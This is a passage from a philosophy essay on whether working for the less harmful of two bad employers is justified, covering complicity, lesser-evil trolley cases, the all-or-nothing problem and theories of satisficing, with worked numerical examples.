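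Luban considers four reasons why they should have resigned: that they could do no good by staying, that resigning would have inspired others, that staying would corrupt their judgement, and that their presence would help to make the regime seem normal. He finds that the first three did not apply to either man, and that the concrete good they did far outweighed any part they played in making the regime seem normal. He grants that the regime would have collapsed if everyone had gone home, but very few people were going to. This is a strong point, because Moltke could choose only whether he himself resigned, and Luban sees no sign that others would have followed.

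The evidence for Lösener is weaker than the evidence for Moltke. Much of it comes from his own memoir and testimony, and Luban himself doubts some of the claims. An exemption on paper did not guarantee anyone's safety, and Lösener's superior, who was partly on his side, might not have replaced him with a fanatic if he had left. The cases of these two prominent men are enough to refute a rule that one must always leave, because they show that staying can work, but they don't show how often it does.

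Luban's defence covers only officials who keep resisting and who have room to manoeuvre and some allies. He thinks Arendt is right about the others. He also warns of the "effectiveness trap", in which officials stay silent on today's issue to preserve their influence for a later one. The term comes from James Thomson, who resigned from the US government over the Vietnam War. The housing official falls into this trap if he saves his refusal for month 6, when refusing needs more than twice the chance of success it needed in month 1.

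### Extrication

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady uses the term "extrication" for the situation of someone who is already involved in a wrong and can't end it at once. In his example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a political leader inherits an unjust war. Pulling the troops out immediately might endanger innocent people or be politically impossible, so the leader continues the war for a time to end it in a way that protects more people.

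Coady thinks this can be defensible, but only temporarily. He objects that such cases are usually described as if the leader's circumstances were fixed. The leader has a duty to change the circumstances that made the wrong seem necessary, for instance by removing belligerent officials from the defence ministry and rethinking the alliances that led to the war. Without such efforts, he says, the plea of necessity "should ring hollow".

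Leaving a wrongful enterprise is different from joining one in the hope of reducing the wrong. The legal philosopher Victor Tadros has defended joining an unjust war to make the army fight with more restraint. Coady doubts that a volunteer could seriously expect enough influence to make up for the killing he would have to do. He is more sympathetic to a conscript who limits the harm he does and looks for a chance to desert. On this reasoning, the engineer needs better evidence that she can change A before joining it than she would if she already worked there and were deciding how to leave.

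The weak point in Coady's condition is the word "temporary". A leader can sincerely plan to withdraw next year and make the same plan a year later, as Procrastinate might keep intending to write his comments. So the leader's intention is poor evidence that the war will end. Better evidence would be steps that are hard to reverse, such as a public date for withdrawal or troops already on their way home.

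## Whether being less bad makes an option permitted or required

Even if the engineer has listed all her options, ranked them carefully and forecast her own conduct honestly, she still needs premise 4 to get from "A is better than every alternative" to "I may take A" or "I must take A". Philosophers have examined this step most closely in cases of lesser-evil justification, where someone infringes a person's rights to prevent a much greater harm.

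The usual example is a runaway trolley. In Gordon-Solmon and Pummer's version, in *Lesser-Evil Justifications*, the trolley is about to kill five people, and a pedestrian can flip a switch to send it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one trapped workman. Philosophers disagree about whether she may flip the switch and whether she must. Most non-consequentialists hold that she may flip it or leave it alone. Helen Frowe holds that she must flip it. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name, at first held that a bystander may turn the trolley but later denied it, as Lillehammer reports in *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of essays. In the same collection, William FitzPatrick argues that Thomson should have kept her earlier view because it fits reasonable norms for sharing the risk of death in public places.

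The problem goes back to a 1967 article by Philippa Foot, who compared the driver of a runaway tram with a judge. The driver can steer away from five men on one track towards one man on another. The judge can save five hostages from rioters only by having an innocent man executed. Both actions would lead to one death instead of five, yet most people think the driver should steer towards the one man and are appalled at what the judge would do. If "better" means only "leads to less harm", anyone who shares that reaction has to reject even the weaker reading of premise 4, on which the better option is merely permitted.

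The driver's choice is also easier to defend than the pedestrian's. Thomson (1985), in an article also called *The Trolley Problem*, points out that a driver who fails to turn kills five people, which is worse than killing one. A pedestrian who leaves the switch alone lets five people die but kills nobody. If she has to flip it, the duty to prevent harm must be strong enough to require her to kill someone.

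### Frowe's argument that one must turn the trolley

Frowe (2018), in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, defends this by treating such cases as rescues. People ordinarily have a duty to rescue others unless the rescue would cost them too much or violate someone's rights. When neither exception applies, she argues, the duty holds even if the rescue harms an innocent person. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer set out her argument like this:

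1. Anyone who can minimise harm to others must do so, unless this would violate someone's rights or be unreasonably costly for the person doing it.
2. By flipping the switch, the pedestrian would minimise harm to others without violating anyone's rights.
3. She can flip it without bearing an unreasonable cost.

So she must flip it.

"Violating" a right here means infringing it impermissibly. Flipping the switch infringes the workman's right not to be killed, but the pedestrian does not violate that right if she has a good enough justification. People who say that she may flip the switch have therefore already accepted Frowe's second premise. The third also seems true, since flipping a switch takes almost no effort. The only premise left for them to dispute is the first, which sounds like ordinary decency.

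Some philosophers object at an earlier step in the argument. Thomson later held that turning the trolley violates the workman's rights. Alec Walen and David Wasserman argue that the pedestrian would have to become a killer, and that this is an unreasonable burden to force on anyone. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer agree with Frowe on both points but reject her first premise.

They begin with Frowe's own concession that the moral reasons to prevent harm sometimes exactly balance the moral reasons to respect a right, in which case the pedestrian may do either. So the first premise should be that one must minimise harm when the moral reasons for doing so outweigh the moral reasons against, and the cost is reasonable. This change alone would hardly trouble Frowe, because an exact tie is easy to break. If saving five lives exactly balanced the workman's right, then saving five lives and a sixth person's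 leg would outweigh it, and the pedestrian would have to flip the switch.

Gordon-Solmon and Pummer reply that the reasons balance only roughly. If two corporate law firms are alike in every other way, a slightly higher salary at one is enough to decide between them. But someone might be torn between corporate law, which pays better and is more secure, and philosophy, which is more interesting and leaves more freedom. A small rise in the lawyer's salary would leave her as torn as before. Gordon-Solmon and Pummer think that saving lives and respecting the workman's right are as unlike as law and philosophy, so the reasons to save five people may roughly balance his right, and the reasons to save six may too.

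They also suggest a simple model of how many cases might be optional. If saving *N* lives is enough to permit infringing a right, then saving more than *M* times *N* lives is enough to require it. In between, infringing it is optional, so a stricter right, which has a higher *N*, has a wider optional range. To illustrate, they set *M* at 5 and compare flipping the switch with pushing the workman in front of the trolley. They take the right against being pushed to be stricter because pushing the workman uses him as a means of saving the others.

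| Act | Forbidden | Optional | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping the switch (*N* = 3) | Saves fewer than 3 lives | Saves 3 to 15 | Saves more than 15 |
| Pushing the workman (*N* = 100) | Saves fewer than 100 lives | Saves 100 to 500 | Saves more than 500 |

The result depends on the size of *M*, which the model does not specify. If *M* were 1.2, the pedestrian would be free to choose only when exactly three lives were at stake, and she would have to flip the switch to save four. Frowe could accept that with little change to her view. But Gordon-Solmon and Pummer claim only that rough balance is at least as plausible as exact balance. Because Frowe gives no argument for exact balance, their claim is enough to leave her conclusion unproved.

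Their reply weakens premise 4 less than it may seem to. They hold that in the optional range, flipping the switch leads to fewer deaths, but the moral reasons for it do not outweigh the reasons against it. So flipping the switch is not the better option once the workman's right is given its full weight. They reject the direct step from "less harm" to "required", but someone could agree with them about the trolley and still believe that one must take the option with the weightier moral reasons, provided it does not demand an unreasonable sacrifice.

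In *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options*, Gordon-Solmon (2023) goes further and offers three compatible accounts of why minimising harm can be optional. The Parity Account develops the idea of rough balance. The Prerogative Account relies on prerogatives, which are permissions to do something other than what the moral reasons most favour. The Permissible Moral Mistakes Account draws on a category that Harman (2016) defends in *Morally Permissible Moral Mistakes*. Harman defines a moral mistake as something a person should not do, all things considered, for moral reasons, and argues that some moral mistakes are not wrong. On this account, a pedestrian who leaves the switch alone might be making a moral mistake without doing anything wrong.

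The appeals to prerogatives and to moral mistakes would allow an option to be better without being required, even where the reasons clearly favour flipping the switch. They are harder to apply to the pedestrian. The most familiar prerogative protects people from large sacrifices, and she only has to move her hand. Her prerogative would have to rest on something else, such as a special freedom to refuse to kill. Graham (2023), in *Must we turn the trolley?*, also rejects Frowe's first premise and adds an independent argument, originally Frances Kamm's, that one may leave the trolley alone.

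Arendt described a strong version of the least-bad argument, on which refusing to choose is irresponsible. That version depends on a conclusion like Frowe's, that turning the trolley is required. If turning it is optional, a person can decline to take part in a justified harm without failing in a duty. Whether someone who does take part should feel guilty afterwards is a separate question.

### Better than a permitted option, but still wrong

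The pedestrian can save people while giving up almost nothing. When the best option requires a great sacrifice, the case against requiring it is much stronger, and there is a second difficulty, which Joe Horton described in a 2017 paper as the All or Nothing Problem. In this problem, two children face a deadly threat, and a bystander can do nothing, sacrifice both arms to save one child, or sacrifice both arms to save both children.

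Saving both children is the best of the three options, but most people would say that nobody has to give up their arms for strangers. So the best option is not always required. Saving only one child seems wrong, because saving the other as well would require no further sacrifice. Yet saving one is better than saving neither, which is permitted. An option can therefore be better than a permitted option without being permitted itself.

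People often defend what they do by comparing it with doing nothing, but an option's being better than doing nothing doesn't show that it is permitted. Suppose the engineer may stay where she is, because moving would mean leaving a sick father. If she does move, she could cut utility A's discharge by 5 units or another utility's by 15, for the same pay and at the same distance from home. Moving to A would do more for the rivers than staying, which is itself permitted, but it doesn't follow that she may move to A. Someone using the least-bad argument avoids this mistake only by comparing A with every alternative, including any that the engineer has already ruled out.

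Horton accepts the seemingly harmless principle that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, one ought to do the first rather than the second. Suppose the bystander dislikes one of the children and will not save both. Saving neither is permissible and saving one is wrong, so by this principle the bystander ought to save neither. That conclusion would discourage a rescue and leave a child to die for no good reason.

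#### Horton's solution

Horton avoids this result by looking at what the bystander is willing to do. Someone unwilling to give up their arms is permitted to save neither child. Someone willing to give them up to save one child can't use that loss as a reason not to save both, and so ought to save both. If they are not going to save both, they ought to do the next best thing and save one.

Pummer (2019) raises two difficulties for Horton's view in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. The first is that anyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it, so on Horton's view nobody who makes a great sacrifice to help others ever does more than duty requires. Horton accepts this and says the heroism lies in being willing. The second, more serious difficulty is that Horton's view lets people reduce their obligations by being less generous. Suppose two people both walk away with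 their arms intact, one of whom was willing to sacrifice them but, after much anguish, did not, while the other never considered it. Horton's view implies that only the first acted wrongly. Actualism has a similar problem, since it implies that Professor Procrastinate's laziness excuses him from helping his student.

#### Pummer's solution

Pummer keeps the natural judgements about the three options and rejects Horton's principle, which he tests on a more extreme case. Someone can do nothing, press a button that saves a hundred children, or press another button that saves the same hundred and also saves another child's foot. Pressing either button drops the person who presses it into a pit of red-hot coals to die in agony. The person doesn't have to press either button, but pressing the first is wrong, since the second also saves a foot without requiring any greater sacrifice. By Horton's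 principle, a person who is not going to press the second button ought to let all hundred children die, which is absurd.

Pummer proposes a conditional permission instead. Saving only one child is wrong, but if the bystander is not going to save both, they may save one or neither, because saving one was wrong only in comparison with saving both. If three children are in danger and any rescue requires the same sacrifice, the bystander ought to save all three or none, and if they are not going to save all three, they ought to save two or none.

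The rule he used to support this proved too demanding in other cases. It implied that, once a person has set an option aside, they may do anything that was already permissible, or else the best of what remains. In *Supererogation and Conditional Obligation*, Muñoz and Pummer test the rule on an example adapted from Kamm. A woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch. She can keep the promise, break it to stay at home, or break it to save a stranger's life and lose her legs in doing so. Keeping the promise is permissible and so is saving the stranger, but staying at home is wrong. If she is not going to have lunch, the rule requires her to save the stranger, because that is the best option left and the only permissible one. But deciding to miss lunch should not oblige her to sacrifice her legs.

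Their replacement takes personal sacrifice into account at each step. One sets aside the excluded option and then asks whether there is enough justification for choosing each remaining option over each of the others. The woman would lose her legs by saving the stranger, which justifies staying at home instead, so given that she is skipping lunch, she may do either. Staying at home is still wrong when lunch is counted among her options, because she could have gone to lunch without losing her legs.

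Setting an option aside is different from never having had it. Muñoz and Pummer give the example of a guest who could wear a costume to a costume party. Going in ordinary clothes might insult the host because the guest had a costume to wear, and deciding against the costume does not remove the insult. Similarly, an engineer who turned down a better offer from a clean utility last week cannot always judge today's offers as though she had never received it.

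#### Muñoz's solution

Someone can use Muñoz and Pummer's test to work out what is permissible after they have ruled out an option. In *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, Muñoz (2020) explains why the original pattern of verdicts is possible by giving each option two scores. One score comes from reasons, which count in favour of an option and can make it obligatory. The other comes from prerogatives, which only help to justify an option and never make it better or make any other option wrong.

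| | Save neither | Save one | Save both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Prerogatives | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An option is permissible if its reasons and prerogatives together can outweigh the reasons for each alternative. Saving neither child has 1 + 10 = 11, which beats the 10 in favour of saving both, so it is permissible. Saving both has 10, which beats 5 and 1. Saving one has only 5, which loses to 10, so it is wrong. But it is still better than saving neither, by 5 to 1, because only reasons count towards what is better. If saving both were impossible, saving one would be permissible as well. (A rule that permitted everything above some "good enough" score would fail here, since saving one child would pass whenever saving neither did.)

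This account requires giving up a principle that many philosophers take for granted, that any permissible act is better than any wrong one. Seth Lazar and Christian Barry keep the principle by arguing that when both children could be saved, saving only one includes abandoning the other for no reason, which makes it morally worse than doing nothing. Muñoz replies that this explanation does not carry over to the lunch case. The woman breaks her promise whether she stays at home or saves the stranger, so the promise gives her an equal reason against each, yet it makes only staying at home wrong. His reply shows that Lazar and Barry's explanation is not general, but they may still be right about the two children.

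Muñoz's account is still the most useful of the three for premise 4, because it gives a clear reason why the best option is not always required. Saving both children has the most reasons in its favour, but the bystander's prerogative to keep their arms makes it optional. Where a person has no such prerogative, an option that is better than every alternative is required.

Horton and Pummer both apply the problem to charity, arguing that people who may keep their money but decide to give it away ought to give it where it does the most good, other things being equal. In *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?* (2018), Sinclair argues that this conclusion does not follow from the rescue cases. Pummer concedes that stricter non-consequentialists are more likely to dispute the premise he shares with Horton, that one must do much more good rather than much less for the same sacrifice.

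### "If you murder, murder gently"

Someone choosing between two utilities often puts the least-bad argument in conditional form: "if I am going to work for one of these firms, it should be the least bad one." This may well be true, but little follows from it, as an example James Forrester published in 1984 shows. If a man is going to murder someone, he ought to do it gently. Suppose he is going to murder someone. It then seems to follow that he ought to commit a gentle murder, and so that a gentle murder is permissible.

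Clearly it isn't. The faulty step, which philosophers call "factual detachment", infers an unconditional obligation from a conditional one and the fact that its condition is true. On Muñoz and Pummer's account, the "if" limits the comparison to murders, of which the gentle one is the least bad. The man can still refrain even though he intends to kill, so when we drop the "if" and ask what he may do, we have to include refraining, which is better than the gentle murder.

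The engineer's sentence has the same form. It compares only A and B, and A is the better of the two. If she adds "and I am going to work for one of them", she has added a decision or a prediction, and neither makes it permissible to work for A. It is easiest to mistake the comparison for permission when the decision feels settled, for instance after she has told her family she is going into the water industry.

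The missing premise is that she may work for one of these two utilities. If B were the only one she may work for, she could justify choosing it over A, and it would be false that she should choose A if she works for either. So if she may work for one of them, and should choose A if she does, she may work for A. The murderer cannot use the same argument, because he may not commit any murder.

She has to support this premise by comparing A with the options outside the pair. She might point out that the only other choice is a year without pay while she has children to feed, or that the work at A breaks no constraint. How bad B is doesn't affect the premise. If B's discharge rose from 50 units to 500, the case for choosing A over B would become overwhelming, but choosing A over a teaching job would be no easier to justify. Similarly, the fact that a murderer could have used a more painful method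 does not excuse a gentle murder.

It can also be false that someone who is going to take one of two bad options must take the less bad one. Muñoz and Pummer imagine two buttons, either of which would make Alice, an unwilling bystander, lose her legs. The second would also save another woman's life, but the person pressing it would lose their own legs too. Pressing either button is wrong, and pressing the second is less bad. Yet they deny that someone who is going to press one must press the second, because the sacrifice is too great. Similarly, if A paid so little that the engineer would lose her house, and B paid well, she might not be obliged to choose A even if she is going to work for one of them.

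The rule that a worse option cannot help to justify a less bad one has an exception. *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?* (Graham 2023) discusses cases in which a normally forbidden option becomes permissible because another option is available. Suppose someone could save five people by turning a trolley onto a man, which would kill him, or by hurling him at the trolley, which would only paralyse him. If hurling him were the only way to save the five, it would be wrong, because it uses him as a means. But when turning the trolley is also possible, and would otherwise be permissible, many people think that hurling him becomes permissible and turning the trolley becomes wrong. Pummer explains this by the man's consent to being hurled rather than killed, and Graham criticises that explanation.

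The case is a limited model for choosing an employer because the worse option was permissible until the less bad one appeared, and the same person would suffer the harm either way. The engineer can use B as part of her justification for working at A if she may work for B and her work there would do more harm to everyone whom her work at A would harm. She can't use B this way if working there is wrong in the first place.

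### Reasons to choose A rather than B

The engineer can make the same mistake without any "if". She might list everything in A's favour, including its lead of 30 units over B, and conclude that she has strong reasons to take the job. The philosopher Justin Snedegar has written about the view that reasons are contrastive, so that a reason is always a reason to do one thing rather than another. On this view, a list of reasons "for A" is incomplete until she says what A is being compared with.

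| Fact | A rather than B | A rather than teaching |
|---|---|---|
| A releases 30 units less than B | Reason for A | No reason either way |
| A and B pay the same, and twice as much as teaching | No reason either way | Reason for A |
| She could cut A's discharge by 5 units, and B's by 5 | No reason either way | Reason for A |
| A expects engineers to sign false reports, and neither B nor the school does | Reason against A | Reason against A |

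For some considerations, this only takes careful arithmetic. If she scores responsibility for pollution as −20 for A, −50 for B and 0 for teaching, subtraction correctly puts A 30 ahead of B and 20 behind teaching. She doesn't need a special theory of reasons, as long as she doesn't count the 30 in A's favor when she compares A with teaching.

Other considerations cannot have one fixed score. In the lunch case, the woman's wish to keep her legs strongly justifies staying at home rather than saving the stranger, but it gives her no justification for staying at home rather than having lunch, because she keeps her legs either way. Muñoz therefore treats prerogatives as comparative, meaning that the protection they give an option depends on the alternative. The single row of prerogatives in his table works for the two children only because both rescues require the same sacrifice.

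Muñoz gives another example, from Dale Dorsey. A man who wants a new car may perhaps buy one rather than give the money to charity, but he must not beat up a stranger to pay for it. Giving up the car would be the same loss to him in both cases. Avoiding that loss can justify declining to help, but not assault. Similarly, the engineer's salary might justify working at A rather than cleaning the river as an unpaid volunteer, yet do nothing to justify signing a false report.

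Even when reasons are contrastive, B can be relevant to a choice between A and abstaining, because abstaining sometimes brings about the result that makes B bad. If the housing official refuses to sign an order evicting one family, the ministry will evict three, so those three evictions belong in the comparison between signing and refusing. The engineer's case is different unless her refusal would make B more powerful or more polluting. B will release its 50 units whether she takes the teaching job or goes to A.

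## Whether one must choose the best or only something good enough

The bystander who could save two children may decline because any rescue would mean losing their arms. That exception doesn't cover someone who could do better with little sacrifice and doesn't. Many people think that even this person may settle for an option that is good enough. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for this kind of settling, and philosophers have since given it a second meaning. Simon's satisficing is mainly a rule for when to stop looking for options. In the second sense, people may turn down a better option that is already in front of them, which threatens the strong reading of premise 4.

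### Good enough as a rule for ending a search

Byron's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on satisficing explains that Simon thought maximising expected value was beyond human powers, because it requires giving every possible outcome of every act a number and weighting it by its probability. His replacement uses only two grades, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and recommends any act whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Someone who can't see all the options at once can use the same grades to decide when to stop searching. A person who needs a wine for dinner, for example, can stop at the first satisfactory bottle.

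Suppose the engineer is looking for a job and scores each offer from 0 to 100. Every score is equally likely, finding each new offer takes time and money worth 2 points, and she can search for as long as she likes. She needs a threshold *t* at which to stop. If she holds an offer worth *t*, the next one has a probability of (100 − *t*)/100 of being better, and a better offer exceeds *t* by (100 − *t*)/2 on average. Her expected gain from one more offer is therefore (100 − *t*)²/200. Another offer is worth seeking as long as this gain is more than 2, and the gain equals 2 when *t* is 80.

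| She stops at the first offer of at least | Average number of offers | Average score accepted | Average cost | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| 98 | 50 | 99 | 100 | −1 |

Holding out for a nearly perfect job is worse than taking the first one that comes along. "Good enough" here means a score of 80 because that threshold gives the best average result, so this kind of satisficing is a way of maximising. It gives the job seeker no reason to accept a job that scores 85 when she also has an offer that scores 95.

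Simon's searcher knows less than this one. She doesn't know how good offers tend to be, so she would have to guess a standard, then lower it if the offers were poor and raise it if better ones were easy to find. Simon could fairly call this reasonable even if nobody can show that it is optimal. Byron reports that defenders of maximising reply that their theory already allows for limited time, money and brainpower, since it requires people to do the best they can within those limits.

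The threshold also depends on the burden of searching and the jobs available. If each new offer subtracted 8 points from her result, the engineer should stop at 60. If all the jobs in her industry scored between −100 and 0, and each offer again subtracted 2 points, she should stop at −20 by the same calculation. It would be sensible to end the search there, even though the job would not be good. Her average result would also be −20, so if working outside the industry is worth 0, she should never have started looking.

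### Knowingly taking less than the best

In his Tanner Lectures, *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, the philosopher Michael Slote defends the more radical idea that people may sometimes rationally reject what is better for themselves in favour of what is good enough. In one of his examples, as Hurka retells it in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, someone has had a good lunch but would still enjoy a chocolate bar that is free and close by. It seems silly to say that this person acts wrongly by not getting it.

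To show what is puzzling about choosing something only good enough, Byron imagines someone who prefers Zinfandel to Shiraz, has a bottle of each, and opens the Shiraz because it is satisfactory. If her preference already reflects all her reasons, including any wish for a change, the fact that the Shiraz is satisfactory doesn't explain why she passed over the Zinfandel. Slote answers with an analogy to morality. Most people believe some acts go beyond the call of duty, and he thinks rationality, too, may demand only that we reach a certain level.

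Slote also applied the idea to morality, proposing that an act can be right because its consequences are good enough, even if the agent could have produced better ones. This makes consequentialism less demanding than the maximising version. On that version, buying a cinema ticket is wrong whenever the money could do more good elsewhere, and nobody can do more than their duty, because their duty is to produce the best outcome they can.

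Tim Mulgan replied by imagining Achilles, who can magically lift any number of people out of poverty. Achilles picks a number smaller than the total and says that the result is good enough. Ben Bradley strengthened the objection in 2006 by adding interference. Suppose that any result of 60 or more counts as good enough and that the result will be 90 if the agent does nothing. If she intervenes and lowers it to 60, she has still reached the threshold, so moral satisficing permits her to prevent 30 points of good for no reason.

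*Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (Slater, 2023) retells an even worse case from Mulgan. A trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. An agent can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander called Bob so that his body falls in front of it. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills one, which is about 90% of the good the sandbag would do. If 90% is good enough, the murder is permissible. Raising the standard to 95% doesn't solve the problem, because with a hundred people on board, shooting Bob achieves 99%.

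Anyone who accepts a constraint against murder can rule this out under premise 5, before asking whether the outcome is good enough. But a constraint against harming people doesn't rule out Achilles's choice, because he harms nobody. His choice is flawed because he could have done better without making himself or anyone else worse off.

### Limiting the burden instead of the good

The natural way to repair satisficing is to permit a worse option only when the better ones would burden the agent. Jason Rogers developed such a version of satisficing in 2010. In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell proposes a simpler structure he calls constrained maximising. An act is permissible if it does at least as much good as every alternative that is either acceptably burdensome or no more burdensome than the act itself.

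The first part sets the minimum, which is the best one can do without taking on an unreasonable burden. The second part requires people who go further to do as much good as they can for the burden they accept. Achilles has to lift everyone out of poverty, because doing so is no harder for him than helping half of them, and Bradley's agent has to not interfere.

Chappell measures burdens by the willpower an act takes rather than by how much worse off it leaves the agent. He compares someone who has never thought of giving a large part of their savings to charity with a sleepwalker who wakes to find they have scheduled such a transfer. Both would lose the same sum, but the sleepwalker, whose dreams have made the idea familiar, only has to refrain from cancelling, which Chappell thinks is less of a burden.

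Chappell ties the limit on effort to blame, which keeps the view from favouring selfish people, who find it hard to do anything for others. Each person's limit is the effort they would need to show adequate concern for others. If a selfish man needs four times as much willpower as a kinder one to behave decently, his limit is four times as high.

The objection Chappell takes most seriously concerns hobbies. Training for a marathon takes willpower, and the same effort could nearly always do more good elsewhere, so his view seems to forbid it. He replies that a lifelong policy of never making an effort for oneself would be a very heavy burden, even if each sacrifice is light. He offers this only as a sketch. He accepts that anyone who would find it easy to give up every personal project ought to do so.

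Slater bases his own objection on the phrase "no more burdensome". He takes the case of the two children and adds that whoever saves the second child will catch a cold. In the invented figures below, "good" means the overall good after subtracting the bystander's own loss.

| | Good done | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Save neither | 0 | 0 |
| Save one, losing both arms | 100 | 100 |
| Save both, losing both arms and catching a cold | 200 | 101 |

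If morality can't demand a burden of 100, Chappell's rule permits all three options. Saving both children would be better than saving one, but the rule excludes that comparison because saving both is 1 point more burdensome, so a cold becomes an excuse for leaving a child to die. Slater adds that the middle option can be murder. If the agent will lose her legs whether she goes for the gun or the sandbag, and going for the sandbag is very slightly harder, the rule permits her to shoot Bob.

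Chappell says that it is never permissible to do only a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. Slater considers whether Chappell could secure this with a rule that compares acts requiring roughly the same effort. Suppose a donor finds any gift between £50 and £99 about equally hard, but £100 noticeably harder. If £50 saves one child and £100 saves two, the rule lets her stop at £99. If she must then compare £99 with gifts close to it, she will find a slightly larger one that does more good, and then another, until she has given away nearly everything.

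### Weighing the good against the burden

Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, gives up the fixed limit altogether and looks at how much extra good each extra unit of burden would buy. For an option *a* that is both better and more burdensome than *b*, the ratio is:

(good of *a* − good of *b*) / (burden of *a* − burden of *b*)

Choosing *b* is wrong if this ratio is high enough or if some better option is no more burdensome. Otherwise, choosing *b* is permissible.

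Suppose the ratio of good to burden has to be at least 3. Saving both children instead of neither does 200 points more good for a burden of 101, a ratio of about 2, so the bystander may save neither. Saving both instead of one does 100 points more good for an extra burden of 1, so saving only one is wrong. Most people would reach the same verdict, and the cold hardly affects it.

Weber argues that a fixed limit demands too much when the burden is small and the benefit is even smaller. If someone has a spare bouquet that an elderly neighbour would mildly enjoy, and it is raining, nobody would blame them for staying home, although the walk is well within anyone's limit. Weber also argues that a fixed limit demands too little when the stakes are enormous, since someone trapped on a railway line must not blow up an approaching train full of passengers, even to save their own life. This second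 criticism is less damaging to Chappell than the first, because his limit depends on what a person with adequate concern for others would be willing to do, and such a person might be willing to die rather than kill the passengers.

A constant ratio can still be very demanding. If every €50 saves a life and the first €50 is obligatory, the next seems to be obligatory too, and so on until the money runs out. Ulla Wessels has suggested a "bulk discount", which would raise the required ratio for people who have already given a lot. Weber thinks this is unnecessary, because each further €50 hurts the donor more than the one before, so the ratio falls anyway. That is true of most donors, but a very rich donor may have to give away a large fortune before the ratio falls far enough.

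Slater also considered a ratio but rejected it because of a case in which the agent hates Bob. She has dreamed of shooting him, so walking away from the gun towards the sandbag would take enormous effort. The extra life saved is then small compared with the extra burden, so the ratio permits the murder. Weber points out that the version Slater discussed kept a fixed limit on burdens. But the objection doesn't depend on that limit, and it also applies to Weber's view if burdens are measured in willpower. The obvious remedy is to ignore any burden that comes from wanting to hurt someone. Chappell similarly raises the limit for malicious people by the amount of effort they need to control themselves.

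### Ranking acts without requiring any of them

All these views distinguish permissible acts from wrong ones. Scalar consequentialists, most prominently Alastair Norcross, think there is no line between the two. They hold that acts are better or worse to varying degrees, and that the better an act's results, the more reason there is to do it, without claiming that any act is required.

Chappell's *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* discusses an argument against giving weight to the line between right and wrong acts. Suppose either Joe will give an extra $500 to an effective charity or Jane will give an extra $499, and Jane's gift would take her from acting wrongly to acting rightly. A consequentialist should still prefer Joe's gift, because the extra dollar does more good, so the line seems to make no difference to what anyone should want. Maximising also puts the line in an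 odd place, just below the best act, so that someone who does 99.9% of the good they could do has acted wrongly. Slote compared this with the opposite extreme, a view on which only the worst option is wrong.

Scalar views rank options from better to worse, which can guide someone who wants to do better. In a choice between three jobs, that ranking may be all the engineer needs. The usual complaint that scalar views fail to guide action does apply to someone who wants to do the minimum that morality demands, because these views don't specify a minimum.

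Norcross still calls an act "right" if it is better than whatever alternative the conversation has made salient. It would then be right for the engineer to work at A when people are comparing A with B, but wrong when they are comparing A with a utility that releases almost nothing. This fits the way people talk, but Chappell objects that a line drawn this way has no moral significance, so nobody should care which side of it they are on.

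He suggests that maximising concerns what we have most reason to do, satisficing concerns what we deserve blame for failing to do, and the scalar ranking concerns how much better one act is than another. On this account, Jane's last dollar might affect whether she deserves blame without making her gift more valuable than Joe's. "Required" in premise 4 also becomes ambiguous. If A is the engineer's best option, she may have most reason to take it yet deserve no blame for choosing something slightly worse.

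### When every option is bad

The examples that make satisficing attractive, such as the chocolate bar, involve people who are already doing well. The least-bad argument is for people who are not. Suppose the engineer discovers that a waste pond at her utility is leaking into the river. She has three options:

| Option | Value of the outcome | Burden on her |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | −100 | 0 |
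| Tell her manager, who will patch the leak | −40 | 10 |
| Tell the regulator, who will have the pond drained | −10 | 30 |

Hurka distinguishes two meanings of "good enough". In the absolute sense, an outcome must reach a fixed level of goodness, while in the comparative sense it must be reasonably close to the best outcome available. If the absolute level is 0, none of her three options reaches it, so all three would be wrong under a theory that required only this. Hurka's version also requires people to do everything they can to improve the situation when nothing can reach the threshold, which here means telling the regulator.

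A comparative rule might require her to achieve at least 80% of the best possible improvement over saying nothing. The best improvement is 90 points, from −100 to −10, so she needs at least 72. Telling her manager improves matters by only 60, so she again has to tell the regulator.

| View | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Maximising | −10 |
| Absolute threshold of 0, and nothing more | None of the three |
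| Absolute threshold of 0, or the best available if nothing reaches it | −10 |
| At least 80% of the best possible improvement | −10 |
| Chappell's rule, with a burden limit of 15 | −40 or −10 |
| Weber's rule, with a required ratio of 3 | −40 or −10 |
| Scalar | Ranks −10 above −40 and −40 above −100, and requires nothing |

The comparative rule has a serious weakness when doing nothing would be disastrous. Suppose the leak is far worse, so that silence would lead to −1,000, and the engineer's other options would lead to −100, −40 or −10. The best improvement is now 990 points, and 80% of it is 792, so any result of −208 or better passes. She is allowed to choose −100 even though she could achieve −10, because the disaster she averts is so large. Politicians exploit the same effect when they compare their record with a catastrophe.

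Hurka rejects comparative satisficing for a related reason. It implies that someone who could relieve all of another person's agony without giving anything up may relieve only a reasonable share of it. He finds absolute satisficing attractive for happiness, because it requires us to help miserable people but not to make contented people ecstatic. He doesn't extend it to achievement, because someone with Bach's talent could pass any reasonable threshold with little effort, and Hurka thinks that person would still have a duty to develop the talent further.

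If the standard is absolute, then, the engineer can't excuse choosing the −40 option by calling it "good enough". She has a better excuse for not going to the regulator, which is the burden it would place on her. Going to the regulator instead of her manager gains 30 points for an extra burden of 20, a ratio of 1.5, so Weber's rule with a required ratio of 3 doesn't require it. The same rule doesn't let her keep quiet, because telling her manager gains 60 points for a burden of 10, a ratio of 6. Chappell's rule gives the same results with a limit of 15, but with a limit of 5 it would also permit her to keep quiet.

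### Options that cannot be fully ranked

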